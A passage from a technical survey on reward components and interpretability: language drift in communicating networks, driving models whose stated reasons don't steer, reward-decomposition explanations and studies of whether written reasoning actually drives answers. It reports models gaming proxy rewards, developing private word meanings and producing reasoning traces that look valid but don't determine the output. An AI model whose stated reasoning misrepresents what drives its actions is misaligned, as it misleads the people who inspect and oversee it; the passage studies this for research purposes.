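The language-model term, p_LM(E), is the probability of the message according to a model of ordinary English, so it rewards fluency. The grounding term, p_image(I | E), comes from a model that matches captions to pictures and rewards messages that fit the photograph I. The two β values are weights.

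Requiring only fluency allows messages that are good English but have the wrong meaning. In an example from the paper, the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion", but the network sends "democracy is a political system". The sentence is fluent, and it would also earn the task reward if the second network learned to translate it as a statement about elephants and a lion. The grounding term penalises it because it doesn't fit a photograph of those animals.

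Lee and colleagues measured drift with BLEU, a translation score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences the output shares with a human reference. The table gives scores for the English messages and the final German output. WikiText103 is a collection of general English text, and MS COCO is a set of image captions.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
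| First network fixed, second trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task and fluency (WikiText103) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task, fluency (WikiText103) and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Task and fluency (MS COCO) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task, fluency (MS COCO) and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| Direct French-to-German translation | – | 30.73 |

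When training used only the task reward, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, one message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The second network still produced a nearly correct German sentence about an older man in a black shirt.

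Some words took on new meanings. One pair of networks used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the English reference contained "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words. The second network still translated the message correctly, but a reader who knew English would misunderstand it. Lee and colleagues found no such substitutions when they used both added terms.

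The fluency term restored much of the messages' grammar but lost some of their description, which the grounding term brought back. The researchers counted how often a message included a word of a given type when the reference did. For adjectives, this share was 32% with the task reward alone, 21% with the fluency term added, and 33% with both terms. For the word "to", the shares were 22%, 55% and 62%.

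The choice of language model mattered at least as much as the grounding. A fluency term trained on image captions gave a higher English score than the general one combined with grounding. The benefit of grounding is also less certain than the averages suggest. With WikiText103, it raised the average English score by 2 points, but the standard deviations over three runs were 1.25 and 1.91. A statistical test on individual sentences found a significant difference, although it compared only the middle run of each method.

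Fixing the first network prevents drift completely, but it loses much of the improvement in German. The version with WikiText103 and grounding scored 5.5 points higher in German than the fixed version and 3.5 points lower in English. The constraints also raised the German score above what the task reward achieved alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by narrowing the range of languages the networks could converge on.

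Both terms are proxies, because neither compares the message with a correct English translation; the researchers used the English reference captions only for evaluation. A message could therefore be fluent and fit the photograph without meaning the same as the French. The evaluation was not entirely independent of the reward, because the grounding model's training data came from Flickr30k, the source of Multi30k's photographs, and probably included English captions for many of the same scenes.

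BLEU is imperfect too. "A pair of elephants and a large feline" keeps most of the meaning of "2 elephants and 1 lion", but it would score poorly because the wording is different.

### Limiting drift without an added reward

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, left the reward unchanged and altered the training procedure instead. Their method starts with a pretrained pair of networks, called the student, and repeats four steps:

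1. Copy the student pair to make a teacher pair.
2. Train the teacher pair on the task for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher's first network write messages for a set of inputs, and briefly train the student's first network to imitate them.
4. Train the student's second network on the new messages while keeping the first one fixed.

The idea comes from research on how human languages change between generations. A learner who hears only a few examples picks up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones. Limiting the imitation in step 3 is meant to have the same effect, so that the student learns what helped with the task but not the teacher's odd usages. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, which supports this explanation.

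Lu and colleagues tested the method on the same translation task. Their training algorithm and starting scores differed from those of the earlier experiment, so the final scores aren't directly comparable. In their baseline, training on the task alone raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at about its starting level. Keeping the first network fixed raised the German score by only 5.3 points.

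A simpler alternative is to keep training on the original human translations alongside the task. With a low weight on those translations, German improved by 11.8 points but English still drifted. Two higher weights stopped the drift, but final German scores were 0.9 and 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. The 0.9-point gap is modest, but this approach requires a good set of human examples throughout training, whereas seeded iterated learning requires them only to train the first student.

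The protection lasts only while the cycle continues. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and trained on the task as usual, the English score soon fell sharply while German kept improving. The task reward had never favoured English, so nothing preserved it once the imitation stopped.

The method may also protect grammar better than meaning. The English became more fluent during training, but a model using the messages to pick out the right photograph did no better than before. A consistent substitution such as "punk" for "child" is about as easy to imitate as the original word, so brief imitation may not remove it. Starting each cycle from the previous student makes large changes less likely, but it doesn't compare the words with their intended meanings.

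### A plan between two modules

More recent systems use larger language models and longer messages. In *DecomposeR*, Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to research a question on the web and write a report. The model has two roles, each with its own set of additional weights. As a planner, it writes a plan as a graph. Some nodes contain search queries, others describe partial reports and the points they must cover, and a last node describes the final answer. The planner revises the plan once after seeing the search results. As an answerer, the model then writes the partial reports and combines them.

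The planner's reward is

valid × (0.4 × coverage + 0.3 × search quality + 0.3 × structure)

The first factor is 0 if the graph breaks the format rules and 1 otherwise. Coverage measures how closely the plan's text resembles a list, written in advance by another language model, of points that a good answer should include. Search quality rewards queries that are relevant and different from one another. Structure rewards plans with several branches that share evidence. The breadth score for k searches is 1 − 1/k, which discourages padding because a second search adds 0.5 but a fifth adds only 0.05.

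The answerer has a different reward:

0.5 × execution + 0.25 × judged quality + 0.25 × branch use

Execution measures how well each partial report covers its assigned points. A language model judges the quality of the final answer. Branch use is the average share of a partial report's content words that also appear in the final answer.

The planner trains first, and its reward doesn't depend on anything the answerer writes. The answerer then trains on fixed plans. Unlike the first translation network, the planner therefore can't gain reward by developing a code that only this answerer understands.

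Hussain and colleagues also gave the plans to GPT-4.1, which had not trained with any of the planners. Its average score over three benchmarks was 49.6 with the DecomposeR planner, 46.8 with a planner trained jointly with its answerer, and 44.2 with a planner trained only to copy examples. The DecomposeR plans were therefore useful to a model that had not learned to interpret them. GPT-4.1 also scored higher with the jointly trained planner than with the one that copied examples, so there is no sign that joint training produced plans only its own answerer could understand.

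Separate training averaged 51.7 and joint training 47.4, each with its own answerer. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the roles separately, because the joint version also replaced the component rewards with a single reward based on the final answer.

The planner's reward measures the plan's topics and structure, on the assumption that getting these right will lead to a good investigation. The test with GPT-4.1 gives this assumption some support. As Hussain and colleagues acknowledge, similarity scores can still credit a plan that mentions a topic but omits the right question about it.

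Branch use has a larger gap between measurement and assumption. The reward measures the vocabulary that the final answer shares with the partial reports, and assumes that the answer depends on them. When the researchers removed this reward, the overlap fell from 0.82 to 0.61, while benchmark scores fell by only about one point. They conclude that the answerer was increasingly ignoring its partial reports. But the answerer also sees the cited evidence, so it could work from that and still use many of the same words. Longer answers can also raise the overlap, and answers grew longer during training.

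### Descriptions that can replace an image

The second translation network received only the English message, so it had to use the message even after its meaning had changed. Models that write about an image before answering have a different weakness. Their text may be readable, but they can still answer directly from the image.

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's written description of an image can replace the image. During training, the model first sees an image and a question, writes a description, reasons about it and gives an answer. The same model then receives only the question and its description. The description earns a reward of 1 if the model answers correctly this second time, and 0 otherwise. The training program calculates a separate advantage for the original answer.

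Suppose the image shows boxes of pens and the question asks how many pens there are. The description "Several boxes of pens" would fail, while "12 boxes with 8 pens in each" would pass. "There are 96 pens" would also pass, although it leaves out the details a person would need to check the count. If a question can be answered from general knowledge, even an empty description could pass.

The reward therefore measures whether the description is enough for this model to find the answer. It doesn't check whether the description is accurate, whether the model used it when it could also see the image, or whether other readers would understand it the same way. Because the same network writes and reads the description, a private meaning like that of "punk" could go unnoticed.

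A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 52.2% on seven benchmarks with this method, compared with 50.7% after training on answers alone. To look for shortcuts, Li and colleagues gave the descriptions to a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted a shortcut when the trained model had answered correctly but Gemini could not find the right answer from the description. This is a stronger test of the text than the reward, because there is no reason to expect Gemini to share a private code with the trained model.

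The evidence that the description reward reduces shortcuts is weak. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the reward lowered the shortcut rate on five benchmarks and raised it on two. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell on three, rose on three and stayed the same on one. The plain average over the seven benchmarks fell from 9.1% to 8.4% for the smaller model and was 8.7% with or without the reward for the larger one. The paper reports different averages, which show a small improvement for both models. The measure can also count a correct answer as a shortcut when the model looked at the relevant detail but didn't write it down.

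### Stated reasons and driving

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, briefly writes out its reasoning, and then produces a trajectory for the next six seconds. During reinforcement learning, one reward measured the quality of the reasoning and another measured whether the reasoning agreed with the trajectory.

For the quality reward, a language model scored the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation. For the agreement reward, a program converted the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", then extracted the intended behaviour from the reasoning and compared it with those actions. The reward was 1 if the two matched in both speed and steering, and 0 if they didn't or if the program couldn't identify an intention.

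The table gives results for a version with 0.5 billion parameters. Path error is the average distance between the predicted path and the recorded one.

| Training | Reasoning score | Agreement | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
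| Reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the reasoning alone made the explanations better but less consistent with the driving. Adding the agreement reward reversed the drop in consistency without lowering the reasoning score. Rewarding a message's quality therefore doesn't ensure that another part of the system will act on it.

The agreement reward measures whether the reasoning and the trajectory match. A match doesn't show that the trajectory follows from the reasoning, because the part of the model that produces the trajectory also has access to features from the images and the car's motion. It could produce a braking trajectory based on a pedestrian in the images, while the text separately mentions the same pedestrian. The model can also earn the reward by changing its explanation to fit a path it would have chosen anyway.

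In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by editing the reasoning of four driving models. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and kept the images the same. Because any change of wording might affect the trajectory slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The remaining effect was small compared with that of blanking the cameras.

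The version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had received only supervised training, so its result is not evidence against the agreement reward. They also tested Alpamayo-1.5, which has the same architecture but received reinforcement learning as well. In a harsher test of that model, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration into the same scene and found that they had no measurable influence on the model's trajectory.

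If Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with the agreement reward, that reward did not make the trajectory depend much on the text. *CausalDriveBench* concludes that current driving models produce their reasoning in parallel with the trajectory, not as a step towards it. This conclusion fits the models' behavior better than their design. Alpamayo's trajectory decoder receives the reasoning as input, but it can learn to rely almost entirely on the images and the car's motion.

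## What separate reward components let an inspector see

A driving model's written reasons may have little influence on its steering. Reward components can provide an explanation that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Many agents choose actions by estimating each one's expected return, Q(s, a). This estimate is a single number, so it doesn't show why the agent prefers one action to another. But if the reward is a sum of several components, the agent can learn a separate estimate for each, and a person can then compare two actions component by component.

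In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned this idea into a method for explaining an agent's choices. If Q_c(s, a) is the expected return from reward type c alone, then

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

with the sum taken over all the types. The equation holds because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. It only works for rewards that add up. Liu's product of tool-name, coverage and parameter scores, for example, has no separate terms to estimate.

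### Comparing two actions

Suppose a policy has written 96 in the pen problem and can either write the next sub-answer or give its final answer immediately. The table treats each line as one action and uses invented values for four types of reward.

| Reward type | Write the next sub-answer | Answer at once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.80 | 0.30 | +0.50 |
| Sub-answers | 0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
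| Layout | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Length penalty | −0.70 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.30 | +0.25 |

The four differences above the total are the reward difference explanation. For each type, it is

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

where a₁ is the preferred action and a₂ the alternative. The policy prefers to write the next sub-answer, despite the length penalty, because it expects more reward of the other three types.

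A full list of ten or twenty reward types would be hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which consists of two short lists. The first is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 0.60. The final-answer advantage is only 0.50, but adding the sub-answers brings the sum to 0.80, so the explanation omits layout.

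The second list shows why both advantages in the first are needed. Removing the smaller advantage leaves 0.50, and the second list is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds that amount. Here it contains only the length penalty of 0.60. The policy continues because the expected gains in final answers and sub-answers together outweigh the cost of a longer solution, and neither gain would be enough without the other.

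The table also shows that the choice depends on the reward for sub-answers. Without that row, the totals would be 0.25 and 0.30, and answering at once would score higher. A policy trained without this reward might still not answer at once, because it could learn to write shorter solutions, which would reduce the length penalty and change the comparison.

### Valuing every component under the same policy

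The component values describe an agent's future only if all of them assume the policy that the agent really follows. A 2017 method called Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), designed to speed up learning, breaks this condition. After each move to a new state s′, HRA adjusts the value of component c towards

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward just received and the maximum is over the next action a′. Each component thus assumes that the agent will next do whatever is best for that component.

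Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different rule. Their algorithm first finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total value, then adjusts every component towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

All the components now assume the same next action. For problems small enough to store in a table, this rule provably converges to the best policy and to the correct component values for that policy.

They compared the two methods in a small grid world where the agent can collect gold or end the episode by reaching a treasure worth 15. The HRA agent reached the cell below the treasure, then walked into a wall until the episode ended. After a move into the wall, the treasure component still predicted nearly 15, because the agent could move up next time. The gold component predicted more reward, because the agent could also collect gold. The sum was higher than the 15 the agent would have earned by moving up,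 so it preferred the wall, and it faced the same comparison on the next move.

HRA's components add up to the number the agent uses to choose its action, so they show which estimates led it into the wall. They are wrong as forecasts, though, because they would be accurate only if the agent could follow several policies at once. A person who read the gold value literally would expect the agent to collect gold that it never reaches.

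An algorithm can also estimate values for a single policy that differs from the one the agent follows after training. SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, estimates the value of the policy used during training, including the random moves an agent makes to explore. The agent usually stops exploring after training, but its value estimates still include the consequences of those moves. This mismatch occurred in the first large user study of reward decomposition.

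### What people learned from reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 124 people recruited at a US university who had no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game where it had to attack one of four objects at each decision. The agent estimated six types of reward, such as one for damaging enemy forts and another for damaging friendly forts.

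One group saw only the game. Another also saw reward bars, a chart of the component values for each action. Others saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect each value, or both kinds of explanation. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw the choice and any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions with a rubric.

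Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Those who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps showed a weaker effect (p = 0.086).

Neither explanation reliably helped people predict the agent's next choice. At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At another decision, everyone who saw only reward bars predicted wrongly, apparently because they overlooked how much the agent's own health mattered. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

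The reward bars did reveal a fault in the agent. They showed large predicted penalties for damaging friendly forts, even when the agent was attacking an enemy, though it seemed to attack friendly forts only when it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues traced these predictions to SARSA, whose estimates included random attacks from the exploration phase. Only eight participants noticed the fault. All eight had seen the reward bars, but the other participants who saw them didn't mention it.

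Later studies focused on whether people could tell which rewards mattered most to an agent. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested 127 people on a highway driving game and 159 on Pacman. Reward bars improved accuracy in both games. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With the bars, 44% to 55% of answers about this preference were right, depending on which scenes people saw, compared with 18% to 26% without them. The bars did not clearly raise people's confidence or satisfaction.

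These results are weaker evidence about the agents' behaviour than they appear. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, so the bars were not accurate forecasts. For Pacman, they also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which are the sums of the component values in the bars. The Pacman results therefore measure how well people could read the estimates more than whether the estimates explained what the agent did.

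Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combined reward bars with videos. Each video showed the agent's chosen action next to its second-best action, with several more moves under the agent's normal policy after each. The table gives the share of questions about the agents' preferences that people answered correctly.

| Explanation | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
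|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos of the agent | 0.31 | – |
| Videos of both actions | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Reward bars and videos of both actions | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Combining the bars and videos clearly worked best, although 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked the combination last. It probably helped because the bars give the predicted rewards and the videos show what the agent does to earn them. Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation alone as better than guessing. But each question was about which of two rewards the agent prioritized, and guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. That description can be correct only if people could also give a third answer, such as no preference.

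### Finding faults in an agent

Engineers may benefit more than the public, because they can check a component value against what they know about the task. Juozapaitis and colleagues did this with Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. Near the landing pad, the penalty for crashing hardly affected the agent's choices, which depended far more on shaping rewards for moving slowly and getting closer to the pad.

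Under the shaping theorem, shaping with a potential that ends at zero lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it cancels out when comparing two actions in that state. A large difference between their shaping components therefore means that either the shaping doesn't have this form and could change the best policy, or the value estimates are wrong.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses component values to debug agents with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. It measures a component's influence by calculating how removing that component would change the direction in which training pushes the action. Because the total value is the sum of the component values, this is equivalent to measuring how steeply the component's value changes with the action. A component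 worth 100 whatever the agent does has no influence, while a much smaller one can have a large influence if it depends strongly on the action.

They describe three kinds of fault:

- **Missing information about the state.** In Lunar Lander, the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown when it should have kept rising. The simulator waits many steps before paying the reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so it couldn't tell how close the reward was. Adding the time since the lander stopped moving made the predictions much better.
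- **Impossible values.** The crash component can only be zero or negative, but the agent sometimes predicted a positive value for it. The researchers prevented this by restricting the sign of the prediction, which made the values easier to interpret but didn't improve the agent's performance.
- **A penalty that discourages exploration.** A simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course earned reward for moving forward and lost it for falling. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence, and the robot often stood still. Raising the weight of this penalty gradually from 0.01 to 1 led to more forward movement and faster learning.

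Juozapaitis and colleagues also found positive value estimates for rewards that could only be negative. They traced these errors to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the network's weights. It produced small positive errors early in training, which grew because the learning rule uses current estimates to calculate new ones. Other components could easily have hidden these errors in the total value.

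Learning many values is harder than learning one. The first agent that MacGlashan and colleagues tried performed worse than one trained with an ordinary algorithm. The algorithm trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to counteract overestimation. Part of the problem was that taking the lower estimate separately for each component mixed the two networks and made the total too low. The researchers then took every component from the network with the lower total. With this change and a method for handling conflicts between the components' updates, the agent did about as well as the ordinary one across eight environments.

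These tools need an estimate of Q. GRPO doesn't learn one, so a language model trained with GRPO has no component values to display. An engineer could estimate them by sampling repeated completions and averaging each type of reward separately. All the averages would then automatically describe the same policy.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also breaks down the reward, for an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. A language model rewrites the agent's reward code to return each component separately. The program then runs the trained agent forward in a simulator and splits the expected return by component and by time. This requires a simulator but no retraining. The language model's division may be misleading, because a program can check that the components add up to the original reward, but not that each one measures what its name describes.

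### Locating an error by its score

After an agent finishes a task, an inspector can look at the rewards each part received and try to find the part that failed. *DeCoRL* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) claims that giving each sub-step its own model and reward improves interpretability by 22.7%. The system's nine modules have jobs such as checking facts, doing calculations and assessing style. They process the same input in parallel, and a fixed program combines their outputs. The main tests measure how well the system judges the quality of other models' responses.

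Each module's reward is a weighted sum of a local reward and a contribution reward. The local reward is a reward model's score for the module's own output. The contribution reward compares scores for the whole solution with and without that output:

contribution = score of full solution − score without this module's output

The table gives all the interpretability measures that Gao and colleagues report.

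| Measure | Sequential model | DeCoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in locating errors | 61.3% | 84.0% |
| Precision in identifying the faulty module | 41.2% | 89.3% |
| Average debugging time | 23.4 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Consistency of attribution (Cohen's kappa) | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| False attribution rate | 38.7% | 10.2% |
| Diagnostic precision | 54.1% | 87.6% |

The 22.7% is the percentage-point difference in the first row, so, like the other measures, it concerns finding the part that failed. None of them tests whether a person can understand how a module produced its output.

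This is hard to assess even as a claim about finding errors. The main text doesn't explain who decided where each error was, how many errors there were, or who did the timed debugging. It also doesn't define a "faulty module" for the sequential model, which has no separate modules. Without the contribution reward, DeCoRL located errors less accurately (51.9%) than the sequential model did. So by this measure, dividing the work into modules with their own local scores was not enough to make errors easier to locate.

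Under the contribution reward's formula, the modules' contributions can add up to more than the score of the full solution, although Gao and colleagues state that they can't. Suppose four modules each write one line of the pen solution, every line is necessary, and a solution scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. In rollout A, removing any module lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each module has a contribution of 1. The contributions add up to 4, but the full solution scores only 1.

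In rollout B, where only the last line is wrong, the solution scores 0 with or without any one module, so all four contributions are 0 and don't locate the mistake. The local score has to locate it, and it can do so only if the reward model detects that 29 is wrong. A reward model with finer scores could produce more informative contributions, but the same model calculates both rewards, so both could miss an error it can't detect.

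Exact checks would locate the mistake in rollout B, since its lines score 1, 1, 1 and 0. However, a low score doesn't always show why the answer is wrong. In a solution with the lines 86, 81, 27 and 29, the first and last lines score 0, but the second line proceeds as if the first had been 96. Someone who corrected only the first line would still get 29.

### Equal values from different computations

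Component values show which predicted rewards favour an action, and component scores show where a finished attempt lost reward. Neither shows how the network arrived at its values or outputs. For example, after writing 96, two networks could both predict a reward of 0.30 for the remaining sub-answers, giving identical reward bars. One might have already calculated 81 and 27 internally, while the other has only learned that policies usually do well on short word problems.

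The component names may also apply only to the network's outputs. In the highway agents that Septon and colleagues trained, the same two hidden layers fed a separate output for each of the three reward types. The network could use one internal feature for all three outputs, or several for one, without changing the bars. Anderson and colleagues kept the calculations apart by using a separate network for each reward type, but each network still turned a description of the game into a number through layers with no assigned meaning. Their saliency maps showed which objects changed that number when altered, but not what the layers computed from those objects.

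## Whether the final answer depends on the written steps

People often read a model's written steps to find out why it gave its answer. The steps can explain the answer only if the answer depends on them, and rewarding correct steps doesn't guarantee that. This is hard to study in ordinary language because readers can disagree about whether a written step is correct. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small language models to solve mazes with a search procedure that a program can check step by step.

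### A search trace that a program can check

Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal. The model writes a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, and then gives a plan, which is a list of moves. A* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. At each stage it takes the open cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

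where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It closes that cell and adds the free cells next to it to the open list. Once it closes the goal, it can follow the route back to the start.

The model writes each operation as five tokens. For example, "create 2 3 c1 c4" adds cell (2, 3) to the open list and records that it is one move from the start and at least four from the goal. The checker replays these operations with its own two lists. It marks the whole trace invalid if any operation enters a wall or closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or if the trace leads to a different plan from the one the model gives. A plan is correct if it reaches the goal without hitting a wall, even if a shorter route exists.

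Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 50,000 mazes with correct traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. They then tested it on easier and harder mazes, measuring difficulty by the length of the correct A* trace.

| Length of the correct trace | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 tokens, as in training | 67.8% | 87.9% |
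| 3,500–4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |

On the hardest mazes, nearly half of the correct plans came after an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of A* without its underlying mechanism.

The fall in validity is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer trace. A trace of 4,250 tokens has about 850 operations. If the model got one operation in 1,300 wrong, about 52% of these traces would be error-free, compared with 93% of 500-token traces. These figures match the two ends of the table, although the model made errors less often than this in the range it had trained on. A mistake in a dead end also needn't affect the route.

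Plans that contradict a sound trace are better evidence. In 8.2% of its responses, a similar model trained on 500,000 mazes followed every rule of the search but then gave a different plan from the one the search had found. Some of these may be copying errors, but in each case the answer did not follow from the steps.

### Traces from the wrong maze

The most surprising result came from models trained on swapped traces. Each training maze kept its own correct plan, but the trace before the plan described a search through a different maze. The table gives the share of test mazes each model solved. Wilson mazes, named after the algorithm that generates them, have narrow corridors and no loops. The other mazes have randomly placed walls or open, cave-like spaces.

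| Training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson | Random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, or better, even though none of the traces they wrote was valid, because they wrote searches through the wrong maze. Retraining the random-wall models from different starting weights gave the same ordering.

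The gain over training without traces therefore can't come from searching the maze in the text. Writing thousands of tokens gives a network more computation before it commits to a plan, which may help regardless of what the tokens mean. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the tokens work like an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely. They did not cut or edit any traces, so the plans may still depend on these irrelevant tokens in a way a reader wouldn't recognise.

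The experiment also doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them, since two networks can reach the same accuracy by different methods. Results from a larger, pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, suggest that the meaning of a trace can matter. On one type of maze with long corridors, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after swapped traces and 78.2% without traces. On cave-like mazes, however, it did best when trained without traces.

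### Better answers with fewer valid traces

Valmeekam and colleagues trained the small models further with GRPO, apparently rewarding only the final plan. The effect on validity depended on the model. The table gives results on Wilson mazes before and after this training.

| Starting model | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
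| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% → 63.7% | 89.0% → 52.1% |

The share of all mazes that the random-wall model solved with a valid trace fell slightly, from 36% to 33%. The share it solved with an invalid trace rose from about 4% to 31%, which accounts for the whole improvement. The model produced fewer lines that the checker couldn't read, but it more often closed cells that it had never put on the open list. The Wilson model's trace validity stayed near 98%. Outcome-only training therefore doesn't always make the steps less valid, but it doesn't reward the model for correcting them.

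None of these runs rewarded valid steps, so the study does not test component rewards. The checker could have supplied such a reward, and a run using it would show whether the reward keeps the random-wall model's traces valid.

Other researchers have used rewards of this kind for logic problems. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), the model has to name the earlier statements that each conclusion relies on. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, checks whether the conclusion follows from those statements. Only accepted conclusions can support later ones, and training also uses the solver's results. *VeriLogic* also rewards valid proofs, and uses the error messages from failed ones to guide repairs.

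Unlike the maze training, these rewards make validity part of the objective. But a model could still reach a verdict first and then write a valid proof of it. Researchers have to change or remove some of the text to find out whether the answer depends on the proof.

### Measuring dependence by cutting the trace

Yu and colleagues call their measure of this dependence the causal importance of reasoning. They cut a trace of T tokens after token k, make the model answer at once, and record p_k, the probability that it gives the same answer as before. The probability after the full trace is p_T. The score is

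causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two yes-or-no distributions, it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H is the entropy. In bits, it ranges from 0 for equal probabilities to 1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose two policies both write 96, 81 and 27 in the pen problem and then answer 54. In the table, each line counts as one token and the probabilities are invented.

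| Text before the forced answer | Chance of 54, policy that relies on the steps | Divergence | Chance of 54, policy that already has the answer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 96, 81 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 96, 81, 27 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.23 | | 0.005 |

The average depends on where in the trace the answer becomes likely. If the first line of a long trace determines the answer, nearly all the cuts leave it unchanged, so causal importance is low even though that line was essential. The score also doesn't measure how the model uses the text, so a trace from the wrong maze could have high causal importance if the network depended on the extra tokens.

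Their other measure, sufficiency, concerns what a reader can learn from the trace. A program deletes the final answer wherever it appears. Another language model then follows the remaining text twice, once with the question and once without it, and gives an answer each time. Sufficiency is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

In the pen problem, "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 15 = 81, 81 ÷ 3 = 27, 27 × 2 =" should score 1, because the reader can finish it without the question. "Find the pens left, divide them and multiply by the price" should score 0, because it contains no numbers. Because the measure doesn't require correct reasoning, the trace from rollout C would also score 1, despite its mistaken 111, if the reader followed it to 74 both times.

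### What outcome rewards did to dependence

Outcome-only training of Yu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks they tested and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

On a task about rearranging matrices, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. The reasoning shrank even further in a Llama model of the same size trained on a number puzzle called Futoshiki. By the end of training, its trace was just "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

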